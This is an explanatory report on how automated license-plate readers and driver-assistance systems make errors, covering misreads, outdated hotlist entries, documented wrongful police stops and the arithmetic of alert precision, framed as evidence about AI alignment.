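# Errors by license-plate readers and driver-assistance systems as evidence about AI alignment

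## How does a camera reading become a police stop or a braking car?

An automated license plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate to text and compares the text with lists of vehicles that police want to find. A driver-assistance system uses sensors and software to warn the driver of hazards or take over some of the braking, steering and speed control. Both are narrow perception systems, and their mistakes can lead armed police to stop the wrong family or make a car brake hard on an empty road. The lessons of such mistakes for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, depend partly on where the mistakes arise between the image and the action.

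*What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, traces plate readers to the United Kingdom in the mid-1970s, where they were used in terrorism investigations. The US Border Patrol began using them in the late 1990s, and police departments followed. By 2020, every American police department serving more than a million residents used them, as did nearly 90% of sheriffs' offices with 500 or more deputies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024). Vendors do not publish their cameras' locations, so national totals come from volunteers' maps. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* reports that one such map, DeFlock, listed 133,607 readers in August 2026, about 110,000 of them from the leading vendor, Flock Safety. A month later, Axios (2026) put the total at about 140,000. Both totals are probably low, since Flock counts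 more than 120,000 cameras of its own, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

Driver assistance spread as people replaced their old cars with new ones. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it predicts an imminent collision, to nearly all their new passenger vehicles in the United States. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported at the end of 2023 that all twenty had done so. Systems that also steer are more often a paid extra.

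### From a plate to a police stop

The process begins with a photograph. According to the *License Plate Reader Program Best Practices Guide* (2025) from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), a reader at a fixed site may wait for a signal from an infrared beam or a wire loop in the road. A reader on a patrol car instead scans its own video, at up to 60 images a second, for anything that resembles a plate. Many cameras light the plate with infrared. The plate's coating reflects the light but the characters do not, so the text stands out even at night. Temporary plates lack this coating, so the camera can read them only in visible light.

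The software then finds the plate in the picture. AAMVA counts this among the hardest steps, because bumper stickers and other lettering can look like a plate. Next, the software separates the pixels of the characters from the background and assigns each shape a letter or digit. It may read a worn B as an 8, or a 6 as a G. Plate frames cover the edges of characters, and the shape of a 4 varies with the state's typeface.

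Identifying the state that issued the plate is a separate step, which some systems skip. It matters because two states can issue the same characters. It has also become harder as the number of plate designs has grown, from 1,965 in 2009 to 3,697 in 2024 in seven states that AAMVA sampled. A *misread* is a reading with at least one wrong character or the wrong issuing state.

Recognition software usually gives each reading a *confidence score*, a number expressing how strongly the image supports it. The score can be treated as the probability that the reading is right only if someone has checked the scores against a large set of known plates and adjusted them. Two research systems use these scores in different ways. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a system that keeps a reading only if its score exceeds 0.4 and the text fits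 the Romanian plate format. After at least three such readings of the same car, the system takes a vote weighted by confidence, so that a single frame with an O in place of a 0 is outvoted. *BLPR* (2026) describes a system that checks the score of each character. If any score falls below 15% of the highest score on the plate, or if fewer than six characters are detected, a second, more general model reads the image again.

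Voting helps only against errors that come and go between frames. If dirt makes a 3 look like an 8 in every frame, all the frames will agree on the wrong digit. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* says that its commercial system also filters out low-confidence readings before they reach the user, but it warns that the text may still be incomplete or inaccurate and tells users to confirm it before they act.

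The system next checks the text against the *hotlist*, the list of plates that trigger an alert. Much of the American hotlist comes from the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database where police agencies record stolen plates, stolen vehicles and vehicles used in felonies. The FBI sends out an updated extract twice a day, according to the Congressional Research Service, and agencies add their own local lists. A stolen car returned to its owner in the morning can therefore still be on the list that afternoon, and for longer if nobody clears the record. Police may then stop the car even though the camera read its plate correctly.

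The comparison can be strict or loose. Bruce Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* reproduces an account of a stop that began when police entered "34 DTM" for the plate 34 03 DTM. Flock's cameras flagged a different car, with the plate 34 10 DTM. Flock replied that the match was correct for what police had entered. It said that witnesses often remember only part of a plate, and that officers want to hear of every car that might fit.

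Police can also search for a vehicle without its plate. Flock's *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026) lists make, color, body type and "distinguishing characteristics" among the things the software extracts from each image. An officer can look for a dark SUV that passed certain cameras within a certain hour or, in an example from Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*, for a green sedan with an American flag bumper sticker. Flock's policy counts a match on vehicle characteristics as grounds for an alert, just like a match on a plate. But a match on characteristics is weaker evidence, because many vehicles can fit the same description, while a full plate with its state identifies one registered vehicle.

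An *alert* is the message telling police that a plate just read matches the hotlist. On a patrol car's screen, it typically shows which list produced the match, an infrared picture of the plate and a color picture of the vehicle. AAMVA holds that an officer must validate every alert before acting on it. The officer can catch most misreads in seconds by comparing the picture with the text, and both with the plate on the road. This comparison can't show whether the hotlist record is out of date, so someone also has to check with the agency that entered it, a step police call confirming the hit.

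The Department of Justice requires participating agencies to confirm a database record before taking official action on it, such as arresting a wanted person or seizing stolen property. The answer must come within ten minutes if the request is urgent and within an hour if it is routine. The department classes a request as urgent when the hit is the only basis for detaining a suspect, so the person may already be at the roadside before the answer arrives. A match can be the only reason for a stop, but it does not by itself give an officer probable cause for an arrest.

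So an officer makes the final decision to stop the car, and often has minutes to make it. The officer can follow the car, read the plate again and call a dispatcher before switching on the lights. If police skip these checks or get a wrong answer from them, they may make a *wrongful stop*, which means stopping someone whose vehicle they were not looking for, or were no longer looking for.

### From a sensor to the brakes

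In a car, the software itself often takes the final action, such as braking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the equipment of one model, the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, in enough detail to serve as an example.

The Mach-E has five radar units and a camera at the top of the windshield. Radar uses the echoes of radio waves to measure how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing, but gives only a rough idea of what the object is. Software can recognise vehicles, people and lane lines in the camera's images, but with less certainty about their distance. The car's computer combines the radar and camera data, which engineers call fusion. A radar echo and a shape in the camera image that appear in the same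 place and move together are better evidence of a car ahead than either alone.

Several functions use this picture of the road. *Forward collision warning* flashes a symbol and sounds a chime. AEB applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, or adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Radar alone can trigger the warning when the object is moving, but AEB activates only when radar and camera together give high confidence that the hazard is real. *Adaptive cruise control* holds the driver's chosen speed and slows to keep a set distance behind a slower car. *Lane-keeping* uses the painted lines detected by the camera to steer the car within its lane or back into it.

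Adaptive cruise control combined with continuous lane-keeping is called *partial automation*. The term comes from SAE International, an engineering body whose levels of driving automation American regulators have adopted.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment, as AEB does | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does everything else |
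| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | May stop watching, but takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most legally and practically, but drivers can find it hard to notice. Ford's level 2 system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways at up to 80 mph. The car keeps its lane and following distance for miles without help, but the driver remains responsible for noticing hazards, including those the sensors miss.

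A *driver monitoring system* is meant to enforce that duty by judging whether the driver is paying attention, usually from gaze or from hands on the wheel. In the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. After the driver has looked away for five seconds straight, the car shows a warning, in most cases with a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts grow more urgent, and finally the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

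How long a driver has to catch a mistake depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car at 70 mph covers about 103 feet a second, so a stopped vehicle 205 feet ahead is two seconds away. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before they would hit it. Drivers who had glanced away for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, and none crashed. Those who had glanced away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds and crashed more often.

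An attentive driver often has longer. In the two crashes the NTSB investigated, the stopped vehicles were in view for about 12 seconds and about 5 seconds at the Fords' speeds. But a driver can look away for five seconds before the first gaze alert, and at 70 mph the car travels more than 500 feet in that time. The driver may then have only the second or two seen in the simulator. AEB leaves even less time for review because it is designed to act after the driver has failed to react. A driver who sees that the braking is unnecessary can only cut it short.

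### Terms for the errors

A *false positive* is a report of something that is not there. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes a case from a lawsuit in which a camera read the final 2 of a plate as a 7, and police handcuffed a 12-year-old. A driver-assistance system makes the same kind of error when it mistakes a sign or an overpass for a stopped vehicle and slows the car. Sudden automatic braking with no obstacle ahead, whether by AEB or cruise control, is called *phantom braking*.

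A *false negative* is a failure to report something that is there. A plate reader makes this error when it misreads one character on a stolen car's plate and sends no alert. AEB makes it when it doesn't respond to a vehicle stopped in the lane, as happened in both of the NTSB's crashes. Designers can usually reduce one type of error, while increasing the other, by changing how confident the system must be before it acts.

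The most useful single measure for police is *alert precision*, the share of alerts that point to a vehicle they actually want. It differs from the share of plates a camera reads correctly, because a correct reading can match a record that is wrong or out of date.

A *robustness failure* is an error that a system makes because conditions differ from those it was built or trained for. For example, an image classifier trained on summer photographs may fail in snow, even if its training objective was correct.

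A *proxy objective* is a measurable target that stands in for the goal people care about. For example, a school that wants educated children might reward teachers for test scores, but the scores become a worse measure of education when teachers start to drill for the test. Machine learning depends on proxy objectives because training adjusts a model to raise or lower a number.

*Alignment* concerns whether a system is trying to achieve what its designers and users intend, to the extent that it is trying to achieve anything. A very capable system can still pursue the wrong goal. Most alignment research deals with general-purpose AI, such as language models and the agents people build from them.

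*Overreliance* means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, either by acting on its output or by no longer watching it. The NTSB uses the word for drivers who do not properly monitor an automated system, or who use it in situations it wasn't designed for. A system that is right nearly every time can lead to overreliance as easily as a poor one, and perhaps more easily.

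## What happened in the documented wrongful stops?

Almost every step between the photograph and the stop has gone wrong in at least one known case. In some cases, the camera misread a character. In others, it read the plate correctly, but the software matched it to a different vehicle with the same number. Sometimes the hotlist record was out of date or had been wrong from the start, and sometimes police had only a description of a car. Officers often also made the mistake of acting on the alert before anyone had checked it.

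*Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, has the longest list of such cases. The Institute is a public-interest law firm that represents residents suing San Jose, California, and Norfolk, Virginia, over their camera networks, so it has a reason to look hard for errors. Some of the list's one-line descriptions give the wrong cause.

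### Misread characters

San Francisco police pulled Denise Green over late one night in March 2009 because a plate reader had misread a 3 on her plate as a 7, and the resulting number matched a stolen vehicle. Several officers ordered her out at gunpoint, made her kneel and handcuffed her. They took about 20 minutes to discover the mistake. None of them had double-checked the alert first, according to Nayar, who described the case for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

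In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera read a 7 as a 2. Officers held the driver, Brandon Upchurch, at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Opponents of the cameras, such as Ban the Cams in *AI cameras are everywhere* (2026), often cite his case because the harm was much worse than a frightening 15-minute roadside stop.

Police in Sherwood, Arkansas, stopped an SUV on February 11, 2026, after a Flock camera flagged it, according to the car-news site Carscoops. The SUV's plate was APX 55X, while the stolen plate was APX 55Y. One officer drew his gun, ordered the driver out and handcuffed him. A second officer removed the driver's partner at gunpoint, and she was handcuffed too. The Institute for Justice adds that the couple's six-week-old baby was alone in a car seat in the back. A dispatcher reported only after both adults were in handcuffs that the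 national database had nothing against the plate. The first officer asked whether the dispatcher was sure, and soon afterwards explained to the driver that the two plates differed in the last letter.

A misread leads to a stop only if the wrong reading is on the hotlist. If the camera had read Green's 3 as an 8, probably nobody would have noticed, because most misreads produce another plate that police aren't looking for. In the misreads that do reach officers, the plate on the road differs from the wanted plate by a single character, usually one that looks similar, so an officer who expects to see APX 55Y can easily make the same mistake as the camera.

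### The right characters on the wrong vehicle

On August 2, 2020, Brittney Gilliam was driving to a nail salon in Aurora, Colorado, with her 6-year-old daughter, her 12-year-old sister and two nieces, aged 14 and 17. Police stopped the car with their guns drawn and made the family lie face down on hot pavement. They handcuffed Gilliam, her sister and the older niece while they checked whether the car was stolen, CBS News reported.

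Accounts disagree about what caused the alert. The Institute for Justice says the reader misread Gilliam's plate. CBS News, in a review of wrongful stops, says police matched her Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana.

The official explanations support the second version. Sentinel Colorado's *No charges for Aurora cops who drew guns on handcuffed Black girls*, which draws on the prosecutor's report, says that the car and the motorcycle had the same plate number. Aurora's police chief explained that the readers searched by number without checking the state, make or model. KPBS (2021) also traces the alert to the shared number. So the camera read the characters correctly, but the software did not check which state had issued the plate.

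Gilliam's car really had been stolen some months earlier, and Aurora police had returned it the next day. But the accounts from the prosecutor and the police chief point to the motorcycle rather than to a theft record that nobody had cleared.

Even a camera with perfect character recognition would have sent the same alert. Comparing the states would have prevented the stop, as would querying the national database, which would have shown the officers that they were looking for a Montana motorcycle. The prosecutor's office called what happened to the family "unacceptable and preventable" but brought no charges. The City of Aurora now tells officers to confirm any plate-reader data before they act on it.

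### Entries that were out of date or wrong

In November 2018, Brian Hofer and his younger brother were on their way to their parents' house for Thanksgiving when a reader in Hercules, California, flagged their car as stolen. Sheriff's deputies held both men at gunpoint. The car was a rental that someone had indeed stolen, but police had since recovered it and had not taken it off the hotlist. (Nayar dates the stop to 2019, while CBS News and the Institute for Justice both give 2018.)

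Hofer, who now runs a group that campaigns against government and corporate overreach, told CBS News that officers need to check alerts by hand, but that these checks are not enough because the plate may match a bad record. His own case supports this, because his car did match the alert.

Los Angeles police gave the same explanation after an audit found that officers had stopped people in cars wrongly flagged as stolen. The department said these flags "generally result from the timing of record updates", according to 404 Media's *LAPD regularly pulled over innocent people*. A clerical delay can be frightening for the driver because, according to the audit, officers who believe they are following a stolen car often treat the stop as high-risk. They call for backup, a supervisor and air support, and order the suspect out of the vehicle.

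In August 2026, officers in Brookfield, Wisconsin, pulled someone over with guns drawn after a Flock alert for a vehicle that, according to the Institute for Justice, "should not have been in the system". This could mean that the record was out of date or that it was wrong from the start.

In three Colorado cases, officers mistakenly put innocent drivers' plates on a Flock hotlist in Jefferson County (August 2025), Boulder County (December 2025) and Cherry Hills (April 2026). Police then pulled each driver over repeatedly. Letting a driver go doesn't remove the record from the list, so the next camera the car passes sends a new alert, perhaps to an officer who doesn't know about the first stop.

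Officers make some wrong entries to compensate for the cameras' weaknesses. The Institute found cases in which officers had entered several versions of one plate, partly because they expected the software to confuse certain characters. This makes the system less likely to miss a stolen car, but it also adds plates to the hotlist that may belong to other people.

### The two Range Rovers

The most widely reported wrongful stops of 2026 involved two car journalists testing vehicles lent by Jaguar Land Rover. The Institute for Justice describes both stops as misreads, but the police report points to a bad entry made in California.

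The first journalist, Feder (2026), describes his own stop in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*. On a Sunday in late June, four police cars boxed in his Range Rover outside a store in Plymouth, Minnesota. The officers had their hands on their guns, and a drone flew overhead. They had been following the car through Flock alerts for days but kept losing it because he parked it in his garage. When they checked the vehicle identification number (VIN), a serial number fixed to the car, it did not come up as stolen, but the plate still appeared to be stolen.

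A phone call to the manufacturer revealed that another of its cars had lost its plate, 34 03 DTM, during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The company reported the loss, and the plate was recorded as the shortened "34 DTM" mentioned earlier. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM. He was first told that the Los Angeles police would have to correct the record, but Feder (2026), in *Flock Admits Failures That Put Innocent People at Risk*, names the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department as the agency that entered the partial plate in the national database.

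Feder thought the software had matched a seven-character plate to a five-character entry because it overlooked the plate's middle digits, which New Jersey prints in much smaller type on manufacturer plates. That would make the alert partly a misread. Schneier quotes Flock's reply that the match was correct for what police had entered. The software did not reject a plate for having extra characters, so a full-size 10 would have triggered the same alert. Flock added that it trains officers to notice the difference between 34 DTM and 34 10 DTM.

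If Flock is right about its own software, the shortened entry and the loose matching rule were enough to cause the alert, whether or not the camera read the small digits. Under the same rule, a complete entry would not have matched Feder's plate, which does not contain the 03. The officers could also have caught the error, because the photograph on their phone clearly showed all seven characters. But they might have needed to know how New Jersey numbers its manufacturer plates to see why two extra digits mattered.

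The entry kept producing alerts. An officer told Feder that police were tracking four other cars with the same plate pattern around Minnesota that week, and warned him that police in the next town might stop him again on the way home.

Police stopped Tim Esterdahl in western Nebraska. The Institute lists his stop under June, but his account, Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026), is dated July 15, describes the stop as happening that day, and mentions the Minnesota stop as recent news. The bad record was therefore still in place more than two weeks after police in Plymouth worked out what was wrong with it. A replacement plate for Esterdahl's car had reached the regional fleet office the day before the stop, but nobody had fitted it yet.

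Esterdahl had no complaint about the officer, who concluded fairly soon that the car probably wasn't stolen but had trouble proving it. The manufacturer had never sold the car or registered it with a state in the ordinary way, so its VIN did not appear in the police database. Esterdahl showed insurance and ownership papers, and the officer kept looking for a way to confirm them. The stop took about 90 minutes in 98-degree heat, and the officer spent much of that time checking the alert, as officers are supposed to do.

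### Matches on appearance

In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they relied on Flock's search by vehicle characteristics. The search returned a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Police arrested all three people in that car, and one of them spent nearly a month in jail over the holidays. The Institute for Justice calls this person a passenger in its article and the driver in its list.

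Such a match may rest on little evidence, as in a 2023 Detroit case. Police knew that the car used in a shooting was a Dodge Charger, and used plate readers to find Chargers that had been in the area. A camera had recorded Isoke Robinson's Charger two miles from the shooting. Officers went to her house, handcuffed her, put her two-year-old son in the back of a patrol car and impounded her car for three weeks. The car in the shooting was missing a fog light, but nobody looked at the fog lights on Robinson's car, according to Nayar.

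More cases followed in 2026. Lindsey Isaacs spent 13 days in jail in Florida after police used a Flock image to link her Dodge Durango to a fatal hit-and-run that had happened miles away. She later testified about it to a Senate subcommittee (Slashdot, *Flock Blamed for Wrongful 13-Day Imprisonment and a Police Stalking Incident*, 2026). In Lexington, Kentucky, a driver told police that a dark Ram 2500 pickup was involved in a road-rage incident. Police used Flock to look for the truck and went, armed, to the wrong house at four in the morning (Hughes, *Flock Cameras Lead Police To Identify Wrong Car In Road Rage Case*, 2026).

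The longest jail terms on the Institute's list come from cases like these, in which police used camera records to tie someone to a crime. Besides the month in San Diego and the 13 days in Florida, they include 30 days for a doctoral student in Atlanta and 12 days for another Florida driver. The Toledo detention, by comparison, lasted several hours. There are few cases, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Police can disprove a misread within minutes by checking the plate on the car, but nothing on a red Alfa Romeo shows that they have stopped the wrong one, so the people in it have to establish where they were. A man in Reidsville, North Carolina, whom police accused of reckless driving on the basis of a Flock image, used a Wendy's receipt to show where he had been.

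Other stops on the list have similar causes:

| Cause | Place and date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | Atherton, California, April 2021 | A reader confused an H and an M on a dirty plate; police held a man at gunpoint on his way to work |
| Misread | York County, South Carolina, February 2024 | Police held a driver at gunpoint; the sheriff's office blamed his tinted plate cover |
| Misread | Morristown, Tennessee, June 2024 | A camera took an O for a 0; police held two grandparents at gunpoint in front of their three-year-old granddaughter |
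| Right characters, wrong vehicle | Sedgwick County, Kansas, October 2023 | A camera failed to tell a temporary plate from a permanent one; deputies held a couple at gunpoint |
| Outdated entry | Greenville, South Carolina, February 2022 | Police left a recovered rental car on the hotlist and detained the two women in it |
| Outdated entry | Jackson Township, Ohio, March 2023 | Police failed to remove a plate from the hotlist and detained the driver |
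| Wrong entry | Charlotte, North Carolina, July 2022 | Officers entered wrong information, which led to a woman's arrest |
| Wrong entry | Española, New Mexico, July 2023 | Officers entered wrong information and held a teenager at gunpoint |

### What the tallies can show

CBS News is one of two organizations that have tried to collect these cases systematically. In a six-month investigation, it verified more than a dozen wrongful stops and several cases of deliberate misuse. It concluded that the errors often came from a mix of machine faults and human or administrative ones.

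The Institute for Justice built on that work and on a tally by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, adding cases from media reports and court records. In the text of its review, it counts at least 27 wrongful stops since 2018, most of them after 2022. The list below the text has 37 entries, up from 36 in an earlier version. The Institute attributes about a third of the 27 cases to machine error and the rest to people who entered wrong information or misunderstood the system's output. In nearly two-thirds of the 27, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realizing the mistake.

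The split between machine and human error depends on how each case is labeled, and with only 27 cases, relabeling one moves the share by almost four percentage points. Aurora, which is listed as a misread, is one case that could be relabeled. Sherwood is harder to label because the camera got a letter wrong and two officers then failed to see the right letter on the car in front of them. CBS News's description of mixed causes fits such cases better than a division into two groups. The Institute's third is best understood as the share of cases in which the machine made the first mistake.

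The entries also differ in kind. The one for Roseville, California, covers two years of alerts to a police department and describes no particular stop. Another concerns a car that police towed in Richmond, Virginia, after a Flock hit wrongly placed it near a shooting. Each of the three Colorado drivers counts as one entry, no matter how many times police pulled them over.

The Institute counts only cases involving fixed readers, which leaves out readers mounted on police cars, as well as traffic and toll cameras. It also can't count a case that never comes to light, and most come to light because a driver complained, a reporter took an interest or somebody sued. The Institute says its total of 27 cases since 2018 is probably too low, perhaps by a wide margin. The total is hard to believe as a full count because it amounts to about three cases a year in the entire country, and Colorado alone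 had three repeatedly stopped drivers in nine months.

This way of finding cases probably also inflates the share that involved guns. A driver who gets an apology after a ten-minute delay is less likely to sue or appear in the news than a family made to lie on the pavement. The two-thirds figure therefore describes the wrongful stops that the public has heard about, and the share among all wrongful stops may be much lower.

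The list also can't give an error rate. Calculating one would require the number of stops that alerts led to in the same places and years as the mistakes, and hardly any police department publishes that number. The Institute found only one jurisdiction, Oak Park, Illinois, that regularly reported such errors. The rise in cases since 2023 is just as hard to interpret. The number of cameras has grown, which should produce more wrongful stops even if each camera became somewhat more accurate. Reporters have also started to look for these stories, and the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a broader collection that includes stalking by officers, invites readers to send in incidents it has missed.

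The cases establish that each kind of failure happens, and that some have nothing to do with how accurately a camera reads plates.

### How police and Flock have replied

Police organizations mostly say the readers are worth having despite the mistakes. Pat Yoes, the national president of the Fraternal Order of Police, told CBS News that they are "extraordinarily important" when someone's life is in immediate danger, as in an abduction. Departments are also short of officers, by nearly 10% in one 2024 survey, and cameras can do some of the work. Police credit Flock's network with finding missing people and tracking suspects in violent crimes (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network*).

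Plymouth's police chief told the city council how the cameras helped to solve crimes, and had a slide ready about the Range Rover stop, which someone did ask about. The council voted in September 2026 to cancel the Flock contract. Only the mayor, Jeff Wosje, was against it, saying that he was weighing residents' safety against what was "basically the bad PR that Flock has" (Feder, 2026, *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped*). In Oak Park, the dispute was about whether the cameras helped. The village's oversight board concluded in 2025 that there was no evidence they had played a meaningful part in any local investigation since 2022, and the village ended its contract that August.

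Flock's main reply is that "an alert is a lead, not a conclusion", and that an officer should confirm it. This fits the Plymouth stop reasonably well, where police had supplied an incomplete plate and had a clear photograph of the real one. It is a weaker answer to the Toledo and Sherwood stops, where the alert was false because the camera had misread a character.

In August 2026 the company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, went further and apologized to people the system had failed. He also announced new rules. Police will have to give a case number for each search, except in emergencies, and software will look for unusual search patterns and lock out the user until someone has reviewed them. The default period for keeping data will fall to seven days, although Feder notes that existing customers may keep their current periods. These measures deal mainly with privacy and with officers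 who misuse the system, and none would stop a five-character entry from matching a seven-character plate.

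## How often is a plate-reader alert wrong?

A few cities have counted how many of their plate-reader alerts were wrong. The share that were misreads ranged from about one in five in Seattle to more than two in three in Roseville, California. People who quote such figures often mix up readings, alerts and stops.

### Misreads, false alerts and wrongful stops

The *misread rate* is the share of plate readings that are misreads. The *false-alert rate* is the share of alerts that are false, or 100% minus alert precision. The *wrongful-stop rate* is the share of alert-prompted stops that are wrongful. A camera network can have a low misread rate and still produce mostly false alerts. A police department can receive many false alerts but make few wrongful stops if its staff check the alerts carefully.

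Seattle has unusually complete numbers. According to the Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2023), the city's camera-equipped patrol cars read about 10.5 million plates in 2021 and 2022. These readings produced 10,374 alerts, and officers marked 1,924 of them as misreads. That is nearly one in five alerts, or about one false alert for every 5,400 plates read. The office thinks the real number is higher because officers don't always log misreads properly.

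These 1,924 are only the misreads whose wrong text matched a plate on the hotlist. Nobody counted the others, but there were probably far more. If the cameras got 5% of plates wrong, for instance, they made about 524,000 misreads in the two years, and about one in 270 led to an alert.

The Institute for Justice's widely quoted estimate is that Flock makes "well over one billion inaccurate readings per month". It is based on Flock's claims that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 passing plates and make more than 20 billion readings a month. Those figures imply 1.4 billion misreads, but even if that is the right number, it is a poor guide to the number of false alerts. At Seattle's recorded rate, 20 billion readings would produce about 3.7 million false alerts a month. This is a very rough estimate, since Seattle used a different company's system, mounted it on patrol cars and had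 its own hotlist. It is still hundreds of times smaller than a billion, although officers would have a great many alerts to reject.

### What the vendor's accuracy figures measure

Flock has claimed at various times that its accuracy is between 93% and 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The Institute for Justice reports the 93% as the share of passing plates that the cameras capture accurately. The other 7% could include plates that a camera never read, perhaps because another car was in the way, and those can't cause a false alert. The 1.4 billion may therefore be too high even as a count of misreads.

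Flock also says that its cameras read more than 96% of plate *characters* correctly in optimal conditions, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026). That is a weaker claim than reading 96% of plates correctly. If each character had a separate 4% chance of being misread, a seven-character plate would be read correctly only about 75% of the time (0.96 to the seventh power). The real share is probably higher, because dirt or a bad angle tends to affect several characters on the same plate, which concentrates the errors on fewer plates. But many plates are photographed in worse than optimal conditions, which would lower the share.

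The 99% figure is the hardest to interpret. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops*, applies it to 20 billion scans and gets 200 million mistakes a month, but doesn't say whether it means 99% of characters or 99% of whole plates. If it means characters, about 93% of seven-character plates would be fully correct (0.99^7), so the 93% and 99% claims could describe the same performance. This is only a guess, and the 96% figure doesn't fit it well.

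An officer can't work out from any of these percentages how likely an alert is to be right, because that also depends on how many wanted cars are on the road.

### How to calculate alert precision

The basic formula is simple:

**alert precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)**

In a made-up example, cameras read one million plates, 100 of which belong to wanted cars. The system sends an alert for 93 of those. It also wrongly matches one in every 5,000 of the other 999,900 cars, which makes about 200 false alerts. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 93 ÷ 293, or about 32%. About two in three alerts are wrong, even though the system correctly ignored 99.98% of the cars that weren't wanted.

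The same calculation works for any number of readings. Let *w* be the share of readings that come from wanted cars, *s* the share of wanted cars that trigger an alert, and *f* the share of unwanted cars that the system falsely matches. Then:

**alert precision = (w × s) ÷ (w × s + (1 − w) × f)**

Precision depends heavily on *w*. With the same cameras and hotlist, it would be about 82% if 1,000 of the million cars were wanted, but about 4% if only ten were. So a town with little car theft should expect a larger share of its alerts to be false than a city with a lot of it, even if both use the same equipment.

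The false-match rate *f* depends mainly on how often cameras misread plates and how often the misread text is on the hotlist. A rate of one in 5,000 could mean that cameras misread 5% of plates and one in 250 of those misreads matches the hotlist. A vendor can reduce misreads with better cameras. Police have much control over how often misreads match, through what they put on the hotlist and how strictly the software compares plates with it.

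The next table changes one thing at a time in the example. All of its numbers are illustrative.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 200 | 32% |
| Cameras make half as many misreads | 93 | 100 | 48% |
| Police double the hotlist with cars that never drive past | 93 | 400 | 19% |
| Police enter several variants of each plate | 97 | 400 | 20% |
| Software also checks state, make and color | 90 | 20 | 82% |

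A longer hotlist doesn't always lower precision. If the list doubles and the added cars are as likely to drive past as those already on it, true and false alerts both double, and precision stays at 32%. Precision falls when the added entries create chances for a false match but few for a true one, as with cars stolen in a distant state. Records of recovered cars lower it more, because every correct reading of the plate produces a false alert.

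In the table, police who enter variants find four more wanted cars but also get 200 more false alerts. Loose matching has a similar effect. The "34 DTM" entry was missing two digits, so it covered up to 100 plates of that pattern, only one of which was wanted.

Checking the state, make and color gives the largest improvement in the table because a misread number usually matches the plate of a quite different vehicle. But the check can also hide real thefts, because thieves put stolen plates on other cars. Los Angeles police recovered 24 such plates in two months from vehicles that nobody had reported stolen. Software that suppressed every alert with the wrong make would have missed most of them. It would be safer to show the officer the mismatch and let them decide what it means.

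### What police departments have counted

In 2023 and 2024, Flock sent police in Roseville 1,427 alerts about stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to felonies. The Roseville Police Department found that 1,011 of them, or 71%, were misreads and that 416 were correct matches. Precision was therefore at most 29%, and lower if any of the 416 plates matched an outdated record.

Roseville's count is compatible with cameras that read the great majority of plates correctly, although Techdirt and Jalopnik ran headlines saying the cameras misread plates 71% of the time. In the example above, 68% of alerts were false with cameras that misread only 5% of plates. The count also comes from a single city, where Jalopnik reports that Flock blamed an unusual deployment. Jalopnik also reports that some plates set off false alerts repeatedly, which would raise the total without putting more drivers at risk. The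 cameras also missed some cars that police were looking for.

Roseville police say that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Before any stop, staff must compare the photograph with the hotlist entry, confirm the entry with the agency that made it and check the plate on the car. This is the department's own account, and it does not cover any stops officers made because a correctly read plate matched a bad record.

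Police in Vallejo, California, fitted patrol cars with plate readers and randomly switched the alerts on in some cars and off in others, while saving the data from both groups. Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* published the original report on the trial in 2018. A later account, Mark43's *Why our Police Department Conducted Data-Driven and Experimental Trials*, reports that cars with working alerts were 140% better at detecting stolen vehicles, and that 35% to 37% of all hits were misreads.

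The randomization makes the first result stronger than a comparison between officers who chose to use the readers and those who didn't. The misread share is a simple count, and it applies to that department's equipment at the time. To count the recovered cars, the researchers had to read almost every report, because the records often didn't show whether an alert, a phone call or another officer had led police to the car. They also found many duplicate alerts for lost or stolen plates, which they thought might have made officers pay less attention to the alerts that mattered.

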